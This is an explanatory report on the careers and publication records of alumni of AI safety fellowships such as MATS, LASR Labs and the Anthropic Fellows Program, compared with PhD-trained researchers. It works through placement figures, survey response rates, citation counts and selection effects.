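# Research output and careers of short-program alumni and PhD-trained AI safety researchers: what the evidence shows

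## Short programs and doctorates as routes into AI safety research

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some examine the inner workings of AI models or test them for dangerous abilities. Others design safeguards meant to hold even when a model misbehaves, or work out rules for governments and companies. Few universities offer a degree in the subject, so most researchers have trained elsewhere first, and they tend to enter the field through either a short program or a doctorate.

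A short program is a course or fellowship, lasting from a few weeks to about a year, that prepares people for AI safety research. Participants are called fellows during the program and alumni afterward. A doctorate, or PhD, is a university research degree that takes several years, usually in computer science or a related subject. A doctoral graduate is someone who has finished a PhD. Several published figures do not clearly separate doctoral graduates from people who are still enrolled or who left without the degree.

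### What a fellow does

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs one of the largest research programs, with 631 alumni by its own count in the late summer of 2026. Applicants choose broad research areas and then apply to particular mentors, much as they would to PhD supervisors. Mentors rank applicants, applicants rank mentors' research groups, and MATS matches them. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the cohort that starts in January 2027 will spend 12 weeks, at 40 hours a week, on a research project. Mentors, who are often researchers at AI companies or safety organizations, meet fellows for at least an hour a week and answer messages between meetings. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median fellow reported two hours of contact with a mentor each week. A research manager on the MATS staff also meets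 most fellows weekly to help plan the work and remove obstacles. Fellows submit a written research plan midway through the program and present their results at a symposium in its last days.

The mentor has a large say in the initial research question. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, a page about that year's cohort, mentors and fellows develop the research direction together, and fellows work more independently as the weeks go by. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can then enter the extension phase, a further 6 or 12 months of funded research. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS put the share who continue at about 75%. Many people who call themselves alumni of a 12-week program have therefore had nine to fifteen months of supported research.

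LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts its fellows into teams of three or four. In a preliminary "week 0", they study a handful of candidate projects, judge with staff help which are worth doing, and state their preferences. Each team spends the remaining 12 weeks on one paper, which it releases as a preprint (posted online before any review), a conference paper, or a workshop paper (for a smaller meeting attached to a conference, usually with a lower bar for acceptance).

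In the Anthropic Fellows Program, researchers at the AI company Anthropic pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor over four months, aiming for a public output such as a paper. The program began with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, planned to last six months, and Anthropic wanted each of them to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, so figures from the first cohorts come from a much smaller and longer program than the present one.

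ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is closer to a taught course. About 30 people work through a fixed curriculum in London, mostly by pair programming on set exercises. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The next covers transformers, the network design behind current language models, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside them. The remaining three weeks cover reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), evaluating models, and a capstone project. Publishing a paper is not one of the program's goals, so a publication count that pooled ARENA with MATS would be misleading.

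Not all fellows write machine learning papers. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, covers policy and biosecurity as well as technical work, and most of its fellows complete a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, according to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

The terms of the four main programs, for the most recent cohorts with published details, are these:

| Program | Cohort | Length and format | Pay |
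|--|--|--|--|
| MATS | January–April 2027 | 12 weeks, full time, mostly in Berkeley or London, with a mentor | $19,200, plus housing, travel, weekday meals and a computing budget |
| LASR Labs | January–April 2027 | 13 weeks, full time, in London, in teams | £15,000, plus food, office space and flights |
| ARENA | October–November 2026 | 4 to 5 weeks, in London, taught | No stipend; ARENA covers housing, meals and travel |
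| Anthropic Fellows Program | May and July 2026 | 4 months, full time, with a mentor; shared offices or remote | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing |

Stipends have been rising. MATS offered $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026 and offers $19,200 for 12 weeks the following winter. Anthropic's current stipend is less clear because its program page sends applicants to the job listing. A copy of a January 2027 listing on an outside job board gives $4,615 a week, but that is for the economics and policy workstream, so the safety stipend may differ. Even at $3,850 a week, Anthropic pays more than twice MATS's weekly rate, although MATS also provides free housing. Stipends this high probably make it easier for experienced engineers to leave a job and apply, which would change who the fellows are before any training begins.

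An estimate from spring 2026 put the number of people finishing AI safety research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. A rough count in 2024 put the whole field of technical AI safety at about 500 researchers. The 2026 estimate had no breakdown by program, and counts of this kind sometimes include legal and policy research, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude. It may also count people twice if they finish two programs in the year. ARENA, for example, names MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal among the places its alumni go next. MATS would account for about 360 of the total, since *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (MATS, 2026) gives about 120 fellows per cohort and MATS has moved to three cohorts a year.

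### What a doctoral student does

In the United States, a PhD in a technical subject usually takes five or six years. Students spend the first year or two on courses and on projects that their supervisor has largely chosen, then have to pass a qualifying exam or defend a research proposal. They spend the remaining years on research, choosing more of the questions themselves as they progress. In Britain, where many students arrive with a master's degree, a PhD typically takes three to four years and includes less coursework. A machine learning thesis often combines several papers on a connected theme, and examiners question the student on it before the university awards the degree. Most students also teach, peer-review papers and present at conferences, and senior students often help supervise junior ones.

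A 12-week program at 40 hours a week provides 480 hours of work. A five-year doctorate at the same pace, with four weeks off each year, provides 9,600 hours, or twenty times as much. For a MATS fellow who takes the full 12-month extension, the ratio falls to about four to one. Doctoral students can also try riskier projects, because a failed project takes up some months out of several years, while it may take up a fellow's whole program.

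Some people enter AI safety through a short program after a doctorate in an unrelated field. LASR Labs, for example, has taken people with PhDs in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. They had already learned to do research during their doctorates, and the program introduced them to the field.

### People who have done both

The two routes overlap, since some LASR Labs fellows already have PhDs and some of the program's alumni now do safety research as PhD students.

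MATS has published the most detail on degrees. It reported that of the 60 fellows in its summer 2023 cohort, 37% had a bachelor's degree at most, 40% had a master's or were studying for one, and 23% had a PhD or were in a PhD program. Of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort, 41% had a bachelor's degree at most or were still in college, 30% had a master's or were studying for one, and 28% had a PhD or were working toward it. About a quarter of fellows in those cohorts had therefore at least started a doctorate, but the share who had finished must be lower because the figures combine students and graduates. In a 2024 MATS survey of its alumni, 20% of respondents held a PhD, though some may have finished it after their time at MATS.

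For later cohorts the published figures concern applicants, who need not resemble the people MATS accepted. Cohort 10 ran in the summer of 2026.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Bachelor's or no college | Master's | Doctoral | Sum of categories |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 6 | 1,184 | 46% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 878 | 40% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 38% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 37% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
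| 10 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The reported doctoral share rose for four cohorts and then fell sharply in cohort 10, but the fall is doubtful. The degree categories add up to roughly 100% in cohorts 6 to 9 but only 75% in cohort 10, which leaves about 550 applicants outside every category. Cohort 10 was also the first for which MATS reviewed applications centrally. If MATS reworded the question about degrees at the same time, the count could have missed many applicants who had doctorates or were partway through one. MATS mentions no such change, so this is a guess, but the true doctoral share could be anywhere from 8% to 33%, depending on how many of the uncategorized applicants belong in it. MATS's own commentary doesn't resolve this. It describes a slow drift toward applicants with fewer credentials, including a growing bachelor's share, but the reported bachelor's share fell from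 44% to 35%.

A fair comparison of the two routes has to separate four groups of AI safety researchers: people who did a short program but have no PhD, people who have a PhD but did no program, people who have both, and people who have neither, such as an engineer whom a safety team hired straight from a software job. Published figures seldom separate these groups. MATS counts the work of alumni who have PhDs in its results, and universities count graduates who were MATS fellows in theirs, so comparing the two totals puts some of the same people on both sides. If the 2024 survey is a fair guide, this overlap includes about one in five MATS alumni. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the four groups, so most claims about which route works better are inferred from figures that mix them.

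### Two claims, and three ideas for testing them

Supporters claim that short programs produce working researchers quickly. LASR Labs recommends its program to people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year, and says a published result will be evidence that they can do research. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, previous machine learning experience or published papers.

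Supporters of the doctorate claim that it is the better training for research leads, meaning researchers who choose research directions and supervise others. Their reasoning is that judgment about which questions to pursue comes from years of choosing them, often badly. LASR Labs grants part of this point, since it tells applicants that learning to see which projects are promising "often takes many years", and sets aside its first week for practice at it. The two claims can both be true. One concerns how soon a person can do useful work, and the other what that person can do a decade later, which is longer than any of these programs has alumni to show for. [MATS: four years. fine]

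Most of the evidence for either claim consists of percentages, such as the share of alumni who have safety jobs or have written papers. Readers need three ideas to interpret these figures.

A selection effect is a difference in outcomes caused by whom a program admitted, or who answered a survey, rather than by the training. If a program accepts only people who have already published a paper, most of its alumni would probably publish again even without the 12 weeks of training. Universities choose their doctoral students too, so the same caution applies to the records of PhD graduates.

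The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the program or degree. If a fellow takes a safety team job that she was offered before the program began, the program did not get her the job, but she still appears among its successes. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so programs ask people to guess. Summer 2023 fellows told MATS that without the program they would mostly have worked at a technology company, studied on their own or done independent research, while 13 expected they would have found mentored research elsewhere.

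That same summer, 17 fellows filled in an optional MATS survey comparing the program with what they would otherwise have done. All 17 thought MATS was the better use of their time. Nine said they would otherwise have spent the summer "somewhat less usefully" and eight "much less usefully". If MATS surveyed all 60 fellows, the response rate was 28%. The other 43 did not answer, and any who felt they had wasted the summer had little reason to fill in an optional form.

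## How many short-program alumni work in AI safety, and where

Published placement figures for research fellowships range from a little over 35% for Anthropic's fellows to 90% for LASR Labs alumni. Most of that gap comes from how the programs count. Anthropic counts only the fellows it hired itself, while LASR Labs counts alumni who went to any employer in AI safety or security. The programs also measure placement over different periods after training and differ in which jobs they count as safety work. Few publish enough detail for readers to adjust for these differences. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety programs in 2026 found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome figures.

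### The 2024 MATS survey

One of the two was MATS, which surveyed alumni of its first four programs (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) in early and mid-2024. It received 72 responses, from 46% of those alumni. Of the 72, 49% said they were working or interning on "AI alignment/control" and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. Together they make up the 78% that MATS put at the top of its findings. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and control research develops safeguards for systems that may not.

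That 78% describes only the people who answered. If 72 people are 46% of the group, the group has about 157 members (72 ÷ 0.46), so about 85 did not answer. Among the 72 who did, 78% is 56 people. If none of the other 85 worked on alignment, the share among all alumni is 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all 85 did, the share is 141 out of 157, or 90%. On its own, the survey is compatible with any share between those two values.

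More generally, if a fraction p of the 85 worked on alignment, the share among all alumni is (56 + 85p) ÷ 157.

| Share of the 85 non-respondents in alignment work | Share of all 157 alumni in alignment work |
|--|--|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 78% (same as respondents) | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

Neither end of the range is likely. Some of the 85 non-respondents were surely in the field, since people with safety jobs also ignore surveys. But those who had left for unrelated jobs had less reason to fill in a form about alignment careers, so the true share is more likely to be below 78% than above it. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment work, the share among all alumni would be 57%.

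The range for employment is lower, between 22% and 76% of all alumni, since the 49% who were working or interning come to about 35 people. The other 21 or so were independent researchers. MATS did not publish how they supported themselves, but independent researchers in this field often live on grants that last a few months to a year. One respondent wrote that short-term grants had proved too stressful, and another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". A six-month grant shows that a funder liked a proposal, not that an organization wanted to hire the person, so the 49% is the better figure for readers interested in jobs.

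Even the 49% includes interns as well as permanent staff, and perhaps students. MATS's examples of respondents include a first-year graduate student at Oxford who was continuing research begun at MATS and a PhD student at Imperial College who was trying to turn a MATS idea into a thesis project. MATS did not say which category either chose.

The survey also found that 54% of respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If all 39 gave details, 25 people accepted an offer, which is 35% of respondents and 16% of all alumni. Those 25 are 10 fewer than the 35 who said they were working or interning on alignment. The other 10 may have founded an organization, gone back to a PhD or kept a job they had before MATS. Job recommendations would help at their current stage, according to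 39% of respondents, so a good many had not settled.

### Safety teams and capabilities work

Many alumni work at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which employ safety researchers and also build increasingly powerful models. Most people in the field would not count work that makes models more powerful, called capabilities work, as a safety placement.

In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". MATS had first published 7%, based on five alumni, but corrected it because two of the five had not finished the program within the period and two others had answered in September 2024, after MATS had closed the data. Including the two late answers gives three of 74, or 4.1%, about triple the corrected share. All these shares are small, but they rest on very few people. They also leave out the 85 alumni who did not answer,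 and an alumnus who had gone into capabilities work might have hesitated to report it to an AI safety program.

The three people in the corrected list show how hard it is to decide which jobs count as AI safety. According to MATS, two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. One of those two also did alignment work. The third was at a business incubator, building startups meant to improve AI safety. A count based on employers' names would probably have put all three under safety.

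A reader of the survey asked MATS how many alumni had gone to AI companies in any role. MATS did not give a number, but replied that alumni on the companies' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category, and that some had also chosen capabilities. The 49% therefore includes company safety staff, and readers who think safety work inside a company also speeds up its race to build stronger models cannot exclude them from the figure.

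### MATS's 80% and 75%

MATS's later figures cover more people but give much less detail. In a call for applications to the summer 2026 cohort, Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security and 10% had co-founded active AI safety startups. MATS also advertised the cohort on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where it gave the figure as "about 80% of alumni" without limiting it to those who graduated before 2025. The limit matters because the 446 fellows who had taken part by then included two cohorts that ended in 2025, whose members had had at most a few months to find work after the program or were still in the extension phase.

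By late summer 2026, MATS's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, listed a lower share of alumni working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", at 75%. It also listed a total of 631 participants.

MATS does not appear to have published how it arrived at either number. It most likely searched public profiles. In its reply to the reader who asked about AI companies, MATS wrote that it was looking up where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey data were incomplete and the information was usually public, and that it would publish the results separately. Such a search improves on a survey because it doesn't depend on alumni responding, but it can miss people, and the searcher must judge which jobs are "directly" in safety. MATS seems to define this broadly, since its list of employers includes Coefficient Giving, which makes grants, and part of RAND, a policy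 research institute, as well as research groups.

The 2024 survey allows a rough check on the 80% figure. If 80% of the first four cohorts were in the field, about 82% of the 85 people who did not answer in 2024 would have to be in it, slightly more than among those who did answer. That would be odd if nothing else had changed, but more than a year had passed, during which some people finished degrees and the field grew. The 80% also covers two later cohorts, which may have done better. MATS had also moved from "alignment" to the broader "AI safety/security", so the 80% could be accurate without meaning that more alumni were doing alignment research than in 2024.

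The fall from 80% to 75% is also weak evidence that placements have become harder. The 631 participants probably include the summer 2026 cohort, which had only just finished, and MATS says it accepts over 80% of fellows into the extension phase. In a cohort of about 120, that is nearly 100 people funded by MATS itself. If MATS counts them as working in alignment, its placement rate includes people it is funding. If it includes them in the total but not among those placed, the rate is too low. The choice could change the rate by about 15 percentage points, three times the difference between the two published figures.

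The 10% who founded organizations is a share of people, so an organization started by three alumni counts three times. The first four programs had about 157 alumni and the winter 2023–24 cohort had 63. Even without the summer 2024 cohort, that is about 220 people, so 10% means at least 22 founders. MATS names six of their organizations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception, and Timaeus, which studies how models change during training. Dhan counted only startups that were still active, while the MATS forum post covers any that alumni have co-founded, which would include those that had closed.

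Headcounts and placements also get confused when people repeat them. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with the MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, introduced the program as having some 446 alumni at nearly every AI safety organization. That figure was the number who had ever taken part, and at an 80% placement rate, about 90 of them would have been working elsewhere.

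### LASR Labs' 90%

LASR Labs tells applicants that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". It doesn't give the number of alumni, the date of the count or a definition of safety work. LASR cohorts have had about 12 to 16 people, so one person's career changes a cohort's rate by six to eight percentage points.

MATS says its alumni "are working" in the field, which excludes people who have left. The wording "have gone on to work" could include someone who spent half a year at a safety organization and then returned to software engineering, so it gives an equal or higher share for the same group of alumni.

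LASR lists alumni at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the European Union's AI Act office, Coefficient Giving, and an OpenAI team that tests for dangerous capabilities. Many others have kept working with their LASR supervisors or do safety research as PhD students. LASR doesn't say whether the 90% includes them. If it does, some of the placements are continuations of the fellowship project and others are PhD positions.

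Talos, a fellowship for careers in AI policy, says that 70% of its alumni (58 of 83) have been placed. The counts show the size of the group and that each person changes the rate by about one percentage point. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't give the number of graduates or define "impactful".

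### A count across nine fellowships

In the widest count, an independent researcher collected and hand-checked 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships. The researcher's preliminary estimate was that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The largest groups in the sample were alumni of MATS (218), GovAI, a research center on AI governance (118), and ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge (84).

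The compiler used AI tools to extract people's jobs, then personally judged whether each was safety work, and asked readers to treat the result as a rough indication. A bigger problem is that the dataset includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, which the compiler estimates is between a third and a half of all alumni. If 80% of the people in the dataset do safety work, the arithmetic used for the MATS survey puts the share among all alumni between 40% and 90% when the dataset covers half of them, and between 27% and 93% when it covers a third.

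Again, the dataset probably overstates the share, because people who left the field are more likely to be missing. Someone who has gone into banking, for example, has little reason to list an AI safety fellowship. A commenter suggested that some senior safety researchers also remove the entry to reduce unsolicited messages, but thought this was less common. The dataset also includes people who were still in a fellowship when the compiler collected it.

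This 80% doesn't independently confirm MATS's 80%. A third of the profiles belong to MATS fellows, and if MATS also searched public profiles, both counts miss the same people. Of the nine fellowships, GovAI, Talos and IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) prepare people mostly for policy, and Tarbell trains journalists. Those four account for about a third of the entries, so the pooled share is a poor measure of how many people do technical research.

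The profiles are more useful for counting who attended other fellowships, which requires no judgment. Of the 647 people, 72 (11%) attended another fellowship after the one under study, and 80 (12%) had attended one before. The share who attended another afterward was 20% for ERA and 7% for MATS. Some alumni whom a program counts as working in AI safety may therefore be training in another program. The compiler thought it inefficient that one fellow in nine did a second fellowship at a similar level. The MATS co-director compared this to undergraduates taking several internships before graduating, and said that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

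### Anthropic's hiring figures

Anthropic says on its current program page that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full time on AI safety. In an earlier job listing, with a deadline of January 12, 2026, it said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer.

The two figures don't show that hiring has fallen, because one counts people who joined and the other counts people who received an offer, some of whom will have turned it down. They also cover different cohorts, because the program grew quickly during 2026, so dividing one by the other would not give the share of offers that fellows accept. If the "past cohorts" include all of the more than 200 fellows, 35% is about 70 people. The number is smaller if the 200 include a cohort that hasn't finished.

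Anthropic knows whom it hired, so its figure of 35% doesn't depend on survey responses or up-to-date LinkedIn profiles. It is the most reliable placement figure from any of the programs, but also the narrowest. It is a minimum for the share of fellows who went into safety work, because it leaves out those who took safety jobs elsewhere. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows to work full time on safety at other organizations. Taken literally, that would mean more people than the 35% it hired, and a total above 70%, but the phrase may just mean "many others", and Anthropic gives no number.

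The rate also depends on how many people Anthropic wants to hire. Its fellows work with mentors who may become their colleagues. In the January listing, Anthropic asked for people interested in a full-time role there and said that strong performance might show a fellow to be a good fit, though it guaranteed no offers. The fellowship therefore also serves as a long job trial. MATS and LASR Labs have few research jobs of their own to offer and depend on other organizations to hire their alumni. If Anthropic stopped hiring for a year, its figure would drop even if the fellows were as good as before and found work elsewhere.

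### The late-2025 MATS survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people answered. The results seem to have appeared only in MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of how the program selects its fellows. This source should be treated with more caution than any other in this section. It names no author, and an AI system probably wrote most of it, since it carries the line "Generated 2026-05-10" and includes debugging notes and a remark about something "saved to project memory". It draws on applications, mentor scores and other internal records, so whoever ran it had access to MATS's data. MATS doesn't mention it on its home page, and no public statement by MATS appears to confirm its numbers.

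In its section on alumni, MATS says that 50% to 80% or more of respondents in each cohort work at an AI safety nonprofit or company, but the table above that sentence gives 83% to 100%. The text also ranks skills below connections and a stronger résumé among the things alumni gained from the program, while the table ranks skills first.

The employer columns are worse, and can't be used as placement rates. In one group of 18 respondents, 94% were at an "AI safety org" and 100% at a "frontier lab", meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. Across all nine groups, which hold 106 respondents, the percentages work out to about 101 people at safety organizations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people must be in both columns. Perhaps the analysis counted a safety team at a large company under both headings, or included collaborations and past jobs. About a third of the 106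 also came from the summer 2025 cohort, which was still running or had only just ended when MATS sent out the survey, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them already had jobs at leading AI companies.

The headcount is more useful than the share. If MATS sent the survey to all of the roughly 446 people who had taken part by the end of that year, about 28% responded, well below the 46% of 2024. Even if every respondent worked in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 28% to 100%. According to the analysis, people chose whether to respond, engaged and successful alumni were likelier to do so, and the results should be treated as an upper bound.

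### Where alumni work, and when programs count them

No program appears to publish how many of its alumni work for each employer. MATS lists more than two dozen organizations that have hired at least one, including the large AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The list also includes university groups such as UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Mila in Montreal. The only published evidence on proportions is the estimate from the 647 profiles that most alumni in the field work at nonprofits. That estimate is out of date for any program whose recent fellows have mainly joined companies.

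The date of the count matters because people change jobs. Johannes Treutlein did MATS in the summer of 2022, started a PhD at CHAI, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, where he tests whether the company's alignment methods work. A survey would have counted him as a doctoral student in 2023 and a company researcher in 2025. Thomas Larsen, from the same cohort, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, then founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and now does research at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. All of his jobs would count as AI safety work under MATS's current wording, but the advocacy job would not count as research. MATS features both men on its home page as success stories, so their careers are not evidence of what alumni usually do.

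The first cohort in the 2024 survey had finished about two years earlier, and the last less than a year earlier. MATS also surveyed and interviewed 18 participants in its spring 2024 extension phase about five months after it ended. That is long enough to see who found a first job, but too short to see whether they stayed in the field. Nobody seems to have published where one whole cohort was working at two different dates. Without that, a steady 80% could mean that alumni find safety jobs quickly and keep them, or that some leave early and are replaced in the count by classmates who took two years to find safety jobs.

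## What short-program alumni publish

In August 2026, MATS credited its fellows with more than 215 papers and 17,000 citations. Its calls for applications usually include totals like these, and they have grown quickly:

| Date of the figure | People | Papers | Citations | h-index |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Autumn 2025 | not given | 115+ (on arXiv) | 5,200+ | 32 |
| December 2025 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
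| January 2026 | 500+ | 160+ | 7,800+ | 40 |
| May 2026 | 500+ | 200+ | 12,300+ | not given |
| August 2026 | 630+ | 215+ | 17,000+ | not given |

The rows don't all count the same thing. In autumn 2025, MATS counted papers on arXiv, the website where most machine learning researchers post preprints. By December it was counting papers in general, so some of the extra 35 may be older work that appeared elsewhere. The citations come from Google Scholar, since MATS linked the figure to a profile there when it advertised the summer 2026 cohort. Google Scholar includes citations from preprints and theses as well as reviewed papers, and a profile holds whatever works its owner adds.

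Citations more than doubled between January and August 2026, while the number of papers rose by about a third. New papers take time to attract citations, so most of the new citations probably went to papers MATS had already counted, unless it added well-cited work that it had left out. The growth is therefore poor evidence about the newest fellows.

### Averages and the h-index

By December 2025, MATS had trained 446 fellows, with one paper for every three fellows and about 17 citations per fellow. In August 2026, the ratio of papers to fellows was about the same, and citations had risen to 27 per fellow.

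MATS (2026) reported an h-index of 40 in January. The h-index is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each, so 40 papers had at least 40 citations, and no more than 40 had over 40. At least three-quarters of the 160 papers therefore had 40 citations or fewer, below the average of 49.

An h-index of 40 would be impressive for one researcher, but MATS's comes from the work of several hundred people and can't sensibly be divided among them. An organization's h-index also tends to rise as it grows and its papers age, so it can't be used to compare MATS with a smaller or younger program. MATS's h-index wouldn't change if a cohort published nothing or if citations to its most famous paper rose tenfold.

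### Publications by cohort

The most detailed figures are in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, one of the selection analyses from May 2026. An AI system probably wrote these analyses, and MATS has not publicly confirmed them. The paper uses MATS's own record of alumni publications and counts each person once, under their latest cohort. Cohorts run every six months, with cohort 5 in winter 2023–24 and cohort 6 in summer 2024. The shares below are calculated by dividing the paper's counts.

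| Latest cohort | Fellows | With at least one paper | Share | Median papers | Mean citations per fellow |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
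| 9.0 | 87 | 12 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |

Across all nine rows, 215 of 382 fellows (56%) had at least one paper. Excluding cohort 9.0 raises the share to 69% (203 of 295), mainly because its fellows had hardly had time to publish. MATS estimates that they had had about six months, compared with about two years for cohort 6.0. Even six months looks like an overestimate, because applications for cohort 9.0 had closed only seven months before MATS ran the analysis.

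The 69% is a better guide to what happens when fellows have had at least some time to publish, but it is still approximate. A second table in the same analysis lists 13 published fellows in cohort 9.0 instead of 12 and omits one person from cohort 7.0, though these differences barely change the pooled shares.

With the two rows for each cohort combined, the mean falls from about 44 citations per fellow in cohort 5 to 35, 16, 7 and 2 in the cohorts after it. The share of fellows with a paper follows cohort age less closely. About 77% of cohort 7 had published, compared with 65% of cohort 5, although cohort 5 had had an extra year. Cohort 7 may have been stronger or better supported, or MATS may have kept better track of recent alumni. The table also lists only 51 of cohort 5's 63 fellows under that cohort. Some of the other 12 may have returned for a later cohort and moved to its row, but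 if none of them had published, the share for cohort 5 would be 52%.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, which allows a rough comparison with its later record of the same cohorts. In cohort 8, 12 of 33 respondents (36%) reported a publication. By May 2026, MATS's record listed at least one publication for 57 of the cohort's 96 members (59%). A rise is expected as projects reach publication, but its size is uncertain because only a self-selected third of the cohort answered the survey. For cohorts 6 and 7, which had already had time to publish, the two sources nearly agree, at 74% in the survey and 76% in the record. The survey's bias toward successful alumni may therefore matter less for publications than for jobs, unless MATS used the survey to fill in its record.

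Earlier alumni also account for a disproportionate share of the citations. Multiplying the means by the number of fellows gives about 6,800 citations for cohorts 5 to 9, counting a paper's citations twice if two fellows wrote it. At about the same time, MATS advertised more than 12,300 citations in total. If its record was complete and up to date, at least 5,400 citations went to work by alumni of the first four programs, who numbered only about 157.

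### The effect of the extension phase

The rows ending in .1 are for the extension phase. MATS calls the extension that ran from April to July 2024 "MATS 5.1". It also reported that 75 of the 98 researchers in cohort 8 were continuing into the extension, which matches the 75 people in row 8.1.

Fellows in these rows have been selected twice. For the 2024 extension, 50 people applied and MATS accepted 36. Each needed a mentor's endorsement, a research plan that reviewers rated highly, and funding from an outside grantmaker. MATS still required outside funding when it recruited cohort 7. More recently, it has funded the extension itself, and it now bases its decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work.

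In MATS cohorts 5 to 8, 134 of the 179 people who had reached the extension had a paper (75%), compared with 69 of the 116 who had not (59%). The second group includes both fellows whom MATS turned down and fellows who never applied, perhaps because they already had a job. Part of the 16-point gap must come from MATS selecting people whose projects were going well.

Another part comes from how long fellows had to work. Almost all the fellows in the 2024 extension said they had begun to build momentum in the ten-week main program but were far from having publishable results. The extension also included the May 22 deadline for NeurIPS and the May 29 deadline for a workshop at ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and many fellows planned their work around these dates. MATS estimates that about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program is in the extension, so it is unrealistic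 to expect a paper from the main program alone. Most of the published alumni in the table had about six months of supported work or more, since the extension added four months for cohorts 5 to 7 and six months for cohort 8.

### Forum posts, preprints, workshops and conferences

None of the figures so far distinguishes forum posts from papers at major conferences. A main-conference paper has passed peer review for the main program of a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, which reject most submissions. Workshops have lower standards for acceptance, and preprints may have had no review. Much early alignment research appears as posts on LessWrong, an online forum that does not require peer review.

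In MATS's 2024 survey of alumni of its first four programs, 68% of respondents, or about 49 people, had published alignment research during or since the program. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%. Another 85 alumni did not answer, so the share for all alumni of these programs could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those 85 had published, to 85%, if all of them had. The 68% is almost identical to the 69% for cohorts 5 to 8, but the two figures concern different people and perhaps different kinds of work, so neither confirms the other.

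The 2025 survey asked separately about papers at top-tier conferences. The published percentages run from 13% to 75%, but the highest is for a group of four people. Converting them back into people and combining the main and extension phases gives:

| Cohort | Respondents | Any publication | Top-tier conference paper |
|--|--|--|--|
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| 7 | 30 | 22 | 9 |
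| 8 | 33 | 12 | 6 |
| All | 106 | 68 | 35 |

A third of all respondents, and about half of those who had published anything, had a top-tier paper. Respondents classified their own papers, and some may have counted a NeurIPS workshop paper as a NeurIPS paper. But MATS treated a blank answer as a "no", which would lower the share. Because alumni who were doing well were more likely to answer, the share among all alumni from these years is probably below a third, although some respondents from cohort 8 will have had papers accepted since the survey.

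MATS reported that about 75% of fellows in its 2024 extension had released their research in some form, including blog posts and code. It also reported a 57% rate for papers that had passed review. In the report's summary, this is a share of those who had released something, which would be about 43% of the group, but in the body it is a share of the whole group. The data came from surveys that 16 and 18 of 36 people answered, so the difference amounts to two or three respondents.

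LASR Labs gives the clearest account of venues, though for far fewer papers. Riggs and Robertson (2025), in *LASR Labs*, reported that four of the five teams from 2023 had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR, and that all five papers from 2024 were accepted at NeurIPS workshops. LASR Labs reported a 50% NeurIPS acceptance rate for the spring 2025 cohort. Its most recent call listed three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, including one selected for an oral presentation, which the conference offers to only a small fraction of accepted papers. A paper by a LASR team won a best paper award at an ICML workshop that year.

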